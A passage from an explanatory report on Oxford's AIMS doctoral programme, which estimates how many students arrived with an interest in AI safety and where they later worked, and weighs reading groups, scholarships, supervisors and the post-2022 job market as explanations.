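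AIGI offered Semler and Wybitul a research community and expertise in policy, but both already had relevant interests when they arrived. Semler's AIMS profile mentions technical AI governance, especially verification, and monitoring the written reasoning of AI models. Wybitul had focused on AI safety during a master's degree at ETH Zurich and had twice taken part in MATS, a research training programme for AI safety in Berkeley. The second time, Wybitul worked with a Google DeepMind researcher on finding where a model stores particular knowledge, which could help developers remove it.

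Ben Bucknall is an AIGI affiliate and a doctoral student in Engineering Science, according to MATS's page *Benjamin Bucknall*, but is not on the AIMS student list. The notices for the joint studentship build on *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey by Anka Reuel, Bucknall and others. In November 2025 AIGI announced that Bucknall would return from a research visit to Stanford in the new year to teach AI governance to AIMS students.

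### Reading groups, seminars and teaching

Reading groups are harder to trace than scholarships, because organisers seldom publish who came. Sandberg mentions an FHI study group on advanced AI that discussed drafts of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The book came out in 2014, the year AIMS opened, so most of those meetings must have taken place before AIMS had any students. A photograph in the same history shows an AI safety discussion at FHI on 20 January 2018. The caption names six people, including Jan Leike and Joar Skalse, none of whom is on the AIMS student list.

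The evidence for more recent groups is no better. The TSG Lab invites Oxford students to contact it about reading groups, but its *Vacancies* page gives no dates or members. AIGI held a meeting for its affiliates and wider network in October 2025 and plans one each term. AIMS also runs its own seminar series. The centre's 2024/25 review lists Marine AI, Meta and Continental among the organisations that sent speakers, and does not mention a seminar on the risks of advanced AI.

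Students have also organised their own meetings. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) began as the safety and governance team of a student AI society and became independent in the summer of 2024. It supports people at Oxford who already work on AI safety and tries to interest others, mainly students. One committee member, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, is a doctoral student in Computer Science but is not on the AIMS list. There is no documented case of an AIMS student running or attending a safety reading group at FHI, OATML, AIGI or OAISI. Some probably did, since these groups are informal and nearby, but it is impossible to tell how many or whether it affected what they studied.

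AIGI's teaching is easier to document. AIGI describes Barez's 2025 safety course as its own and reports that it drew a larger audience than expected. A course like this can reach AIMS students before they have chosen a thesis topic, including those who would never apply for a governance studentship or go to a safety reading group.

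## Where safety-minded students went and whether Oxford's links explain it

About one AIMS student in eleven arrives with a stated interest or earlier work in AI safety, AI governance or regulation, the alignment of AI with human aims, or existential risk. AIMS CDT publishes 132 student profiles for the cohorts of 2015 to 2025, and 12 of them name at least one of these topics. The count excludes profiles that mention only a general wish to build safer tools or an interest in AI ethics.

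In the 2019 cohort, three of the ten profiles count as safety-minded. Jan Brauner lists AI safety as a main research interest, James Fox had worked for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Mrinank Sharma mentions "AI ethics, safety and policy" after a longer passage on machine learning. Cong Lu comes close because Lu's master's project was about systems that learn from a corrupt or noisy reward, which safety researchers also study, but Lu presents it simply as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

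| Cohort | Profiles | Profiles that count | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 31 | 0 | – |
| 2018 | 16 | 1 | Andreas Kirsch |
| 2019 | 10 | 3 | Jan Brauner, James Fox, Mrinank Sharma |
| 2020 | 15 | 1 | Ondrej Bajgar |
| 2021 | 12 | 4 | Patrick Benjamin, Amon Elders, Shreshth Malik, Aleksandar Petrov |
| 2022 | 14 | 1 | Oliver Sourbut |
| 2023–2024 | 22 | 0 | – |
| 2025 | 12 | 2 | Avi Semler, Evžen Wybitul |

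Seven more profiles, including Lu's, are borderline, and counting them all would raise the total to 19, or 14%. The 12 already counted also cover both meanings of safety. Benjamin had investigated corruption for a risk consultancy and hoped to contribute to "human-aligned AI". Petrov had a background in autonomous aircraft and wanted to know how to certify that a machine is safe, which is a question about dependability. Petrov's profile describes research already under way at Oxford, so it is weaker evidence of what Petrov wanted to do on arrival.

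### From AIMS to safety jobs

Four of the 12 have held documented jobs in AI safety or governance since AIMS: Brauner, Sharma, Fox and Sourbut. Semler and Wybitul only started in 2025. The other six have no documented job in the field, though some may still be students.

Brauner, whom Yarin Gal supervised at OATML with partial funding from FHI, went into government. AIMS CDT's undated alumni entry lists Brauner's employer as the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees EU rules for general-purpose AI models. Brauner also helped survey 2,778 AI researchers about the future of the field for a 2024 paper listed by OATML. The respondents' combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

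Sharma, who worked with Brauner on the COVID-19 study, joined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in August 2023. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* reports that Sharma led the company's safeguards research team and left on 9 February 2026. In a public letter, Sharma warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. According to The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic*, Sharma planned to write poetry, move back to the UK and "become invisible". The University of Oxford's *People*, a list of Yee Whye Teh's former students and colleagues, still lists Sharma at Anthropic, so its other entries may also be out of date.

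Fox, whose Oxford research combined game theory with causal diagrams, became research director of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a centre that houses safety researchers from universities, companies and non-profits. Fox now leads the AI Safety Science programme at the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences.

Sourbut was a senior data scientist before joining AIMS in 2022. At Oxford, Sourbut studied how people can oversee agents built on language models, and how to keep several AI systems safe when they interact. Sourbut then worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, modelling and evaluating the risk of losing control of AI, according to MATS's *Oliver Sourbut (Oly)*. According to the same profile, Sourbut now works at the Future of Life Foundation, on areas including defensive technology and ways for people to reason better together.

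Bajgar came to AIMS from FHI and has no documented job since, but the bibliography *Ondrej Bajgar* lists papers up to August 2025. Several concern inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. If someone always carries a tray the long way round a rug, the system may infer that crossing the rug is bad. In the active version, the system also chooses the situations in which the person shows it what to do, and it learns most from those where its guesses about the goal conflict. Bajgar had worked on regulation at FHI and seems to have returned to technical research at AIMS, with the same aim as before.

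### Students who turned to safety later

Lewis Smith did not mention AI safety when he joined AIMS in 2017, but he now works on it. ML Anthology's page *Smith, Lewis* lists papers on uncertainty from 2018 to 2020, when he was at OATML, and a 2024 paper with Neel Nanda, Rohin Shah and others on the internal workings of language models.

That research is difficult because a single unit inside a language model may respond to legal language, the colour red and French verbs. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal signals as a much longer list of features. A penalty during training keeps nearly all the features at zero for any one piece of text, and people can often recognise what the few active ones stand for. But the usual penalty also weakens the features that ought to be active, so one with a true strength of 5 might come out as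 4. Smith and the other researchers used one part of their network to select the active features and another to estimate their strengths, and applied the penalty only to the first part.

Lewis Smith has stayed in the field. Smith's author page on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety site, lists posts with Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Smith and Nanda supervised one project in which researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare and search collections of text.

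Tim Rudner, from the same AIMS cohort and also at OATML, did not mention safety on arrival either. The *Robert Trager* page of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) lists Rudner as a faculty affiliate, and Oxford's list of Teh's former students lists Rudner with a fellowship at New York University. Rudner's link with AIGI is as a faculty member, so it cannot explain what Rudner chose to study as a student.

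Oishi Deb, who joined in 2022 after working at Rolls-Royce, is harder to classify. In *Oishi Deb*, Deb describes research that "aligns with AI safety", including a paper on uncertainty in predicting how long an aircraft engine will last. Deb also works on making image-related AI models follow users' goals more closely. Deb's aims may have changed, or the term "AI safety" may have come to cover research that Deb would have done anyway.

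### MATS and the 2025 entrants

At least three AIMS students went through MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, before starting at Oxford. Sourbut took part in 2021–22, when the programme was new, and has since returned as a mentor, according to MATS's *Oliver Sourbut*. The other two, Wybitul and Tom Bush, joined AIMS in 2025.

Wybitul had also held an AI governance fellowship with the training programme Talos, according to *Evžen Wybitul*, a profile by the Bakala Foundation, a charity that supported Wybitul's master's studies. Wybitul's AIMS profile describes "continuing into AIMS" to work on safety and technical governance. By then Wybitul had chosen a subject, gained research experience and made contacts at Google DeepMind.

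Bush's profile mentions an interest in interpretability but not in safety, so it is not counted among the 12. Yet Bush had been a MATS scholar and a research assistant at the Krueger AI Safety Lab, and had published a paper on how planning emerges in systems that learn by trial and error. Bush now asks how to verify that a model reasons safely and how society can withstand security threats from autonomous systems. Other short profiles may omit similar histories, so 12 is probably an undercount.

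Semler has no documented outside training in safety. The AIMS profile attributes Semler's growing interest in safety to the "dramatic expansion in the capabilities of autonomous systems" during earlier degrees at Warwick and Oxford. The Oxford master's course may have contributed, but Semler does not credit any person or group there.

### Where other alumni went

Most AIMS alumni with a published destination went to universities or companies. The alumni page has 34 testimonials, and 27 of them give a destination. Counting each person once, by the first job named, 12 went to universities, 12 to companies or start-ups, and two to public research laboratories. The companies include DeepMind, Waymo, Meta and Shell. Brauner is the only one of the 27 who went into AI governance.

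AIMS selected these testimonials, and most of the writers had only just finished. None of the testimonials is from Sharma, Fox, Sourbut, Smith or Rudner. One in 27 is therefore a poor estimate of the share of AIMS graduates who enter safety or governance, though it does show that graduates usually go elsewhere.

Research on dependability did not usually lead to jobs in AI safety either. Alessandro de Palma, Andrea Patane and Florian Jaeckle wrote theses on checking whether machine-learning models withstand small, deliberate changes to their inputs. De Palma went to Imperial College London and Patane stayed at Oxford, both to continue similar research. Jaeckle moved to Cambridge to work on medical imaging.

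### Aims before AIMS

Many of these students were already interested in AI safety when they arrived. Fox came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and Bajgar from FHI. Alongside his data-science job, Sourbut did "occasional AI alignment research" with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, where MATS began (*Oliver Sourbut*). Elders had worked on AI safety at Stanford, though it is unclear from the profile in which sense of the term. Benjamin became interested in safe AI while working outside computing and took a master's degree in computer science to pursue it.

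Students' aims on arrival seem to have mattered. Four of the 12 who named safety when they arrived have had jobs working on it, compared with one known case, Smith, among the other 120. The count for the 120 is certainly too low because nobody has published a complete record of where they went. But even if the true number were ten, the rate would be about 8%, against 33% for those who named safety.

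Smith's case shows that an early interest in AI safety was not necessary, and Sharma's shows that it could be faint. In the second year at AIMS, Sharma described broad interests in probabilistic machine learning and current work on COVID-19, but did not mention AI safety in the introduction to a personal website. Mentioning safety in an entry profile does not show how firm a student's plans were, since it may have been just one of several interests.

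Students who already wanted to work on AI safety before joining AIMS could still have been influenced by Oxford earlier. FHI may have contributed more to Bajgar's later research than any AIMS course did, although Bajgar went to FHI because of existing worries about AI.

### Supervisors and co-authors

The best evidence for this explanation would be an account by a student who arrived without an interest in safety and later credited a supervisor or colleague with prompting that interest. Among AIMS alumni, Chia-Man Hung gives such an account about robotics, and Ben Moseley describes moving from geophysics to machine learning through the programme. No testimonial on the alumni page gives a similar account about AI safety.

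In the thesis acknowledgements, Smith credits Gal with shaping the research, which was then about uncertainty. The move to interpretability appears in Smith's publications only after the doctorate. OATML gave Smith technical skills that were useful at Google DeepMind. It may have contributed more than that, but the published record does not show where Smith's interest in safety came from.

Sharma's co-authors are a more likely influence. Sharma worked closely with Brauner and Sören Mindermann on COVID-19, then on faster training methods, and all three later contributed to the *Sleeper Agents* paper. The collaboration probably did not create Sharma's interest in AI safety, which Sharma had stated on arrival. Friends and colleagues may have drawn Sharma further into the field, or the existing interest may have had to wait until the pandemic work was over.

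Fox's supervisors probably influenced the method more than the aim. Fox had studied physics and spent a summer at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, before taking up causality and game theory at Oxford. Fox's University of Oxford page lists two Oxford academics as supervisors, and Schmidt Sciences names a third, Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind.

This network extended well beyond Oxford. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a 2023 conference tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt, lists 13 members of the Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies what AI systems have an incentive to do. Five were at Oxford, including Fox and Malik, and the others were at Google DeepMind and several universities. Malik had named AI safety when joining AIMS. On a University of Oxford profile, Malik still expresses an interest in reducing short-term and long-term AI risk, but says the sciences motivate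 most of the research.

Oxford doctoral students outside AIMS could have the same contacts. Joar Skalse, who is not on the AIMS list, took a DPhil in Computer Science under Alessandro Abate, one of Fox's supervisors, and was a member of FHI. Skalse now works on technical AI safety at King's College London, according to the university's *Joar Skalse*.

### Scholarships and desks

Comparing FHI's scholars with candidates who narrowly missed an award would test whether FHI's money made a difference. The scholarships mattered if the unsuccessful candidates dropped their doctorates or switched to other subjects, but had little effect if those candidates found other funding and did the same research. FHI has not published the names needed for this comparison, so only individual cases are available as evidence.

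Brauner had funding from Cancer Research UK as well as FHI and might have managed without the FHI scholarship. But a doctorate funded entirely by a cancer charity might have left less time for language models. In the alumni testimonial, Brauner praises the freedom at AIMS and "the option to explore supervisors", and does not mention FHI.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), EPSRC and DeepMind funded Bajgar's place, so the FHI affiliation offered contact with colleagues more than an income. Fox and Sourbut got safety jobs without any documented scholarship from FHI or AIGI, so such funding was not essential for them.

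The ordinary AIMS stipend may have mattered more, because it let students choose a subject that no sponsor had requested. Kirsch, who mentioned ethics and safety on arrival, writes that the doctorate would not have gone so well without the programme's support. But Kirsch's thesis was about choosing training data, so supporting a student interested in safety did not always lead to safety research.

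### The job market after 2022

The growth of the field helps explain the timing and destination of these careers. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and the European AI Office opened in 2024. Neither existed when Sourbut and Brauner joined AIMS. Companies were also hiring, and Sharma went to Anthropic in 2023. A student with the same interests who graduated in 2018 would have had far fewer places to apply.

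There is no sign that these jobs drew more people who wanted safety careers to AIMS. Ten of the 67 student profiles for 2018 to 2022 (15%) named safety on arrival, compared with two of 34 for 2023 to 2025 (6%, or 9% if Bush is included). The numbers are too small to establish a real decline. Some people who wanted safety careers may have gone straight to a company or institute, or chosen another Oxford doctorate, as most of AIGI's new doctoral students did in 2025.

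The job market also cannot explain why these students took safety jobs while others with similar technical training joined Waymo or Isomorphic Labs. Their earlier interests explain more of that difference. Smith may be an exception, since a researcher in uncertainty could have joined a large company's interpretability team to work on a new subject, without any earlier commitment to safety. The published papers and posts do not include Smith's own account of the decision, which would help settle the matter.
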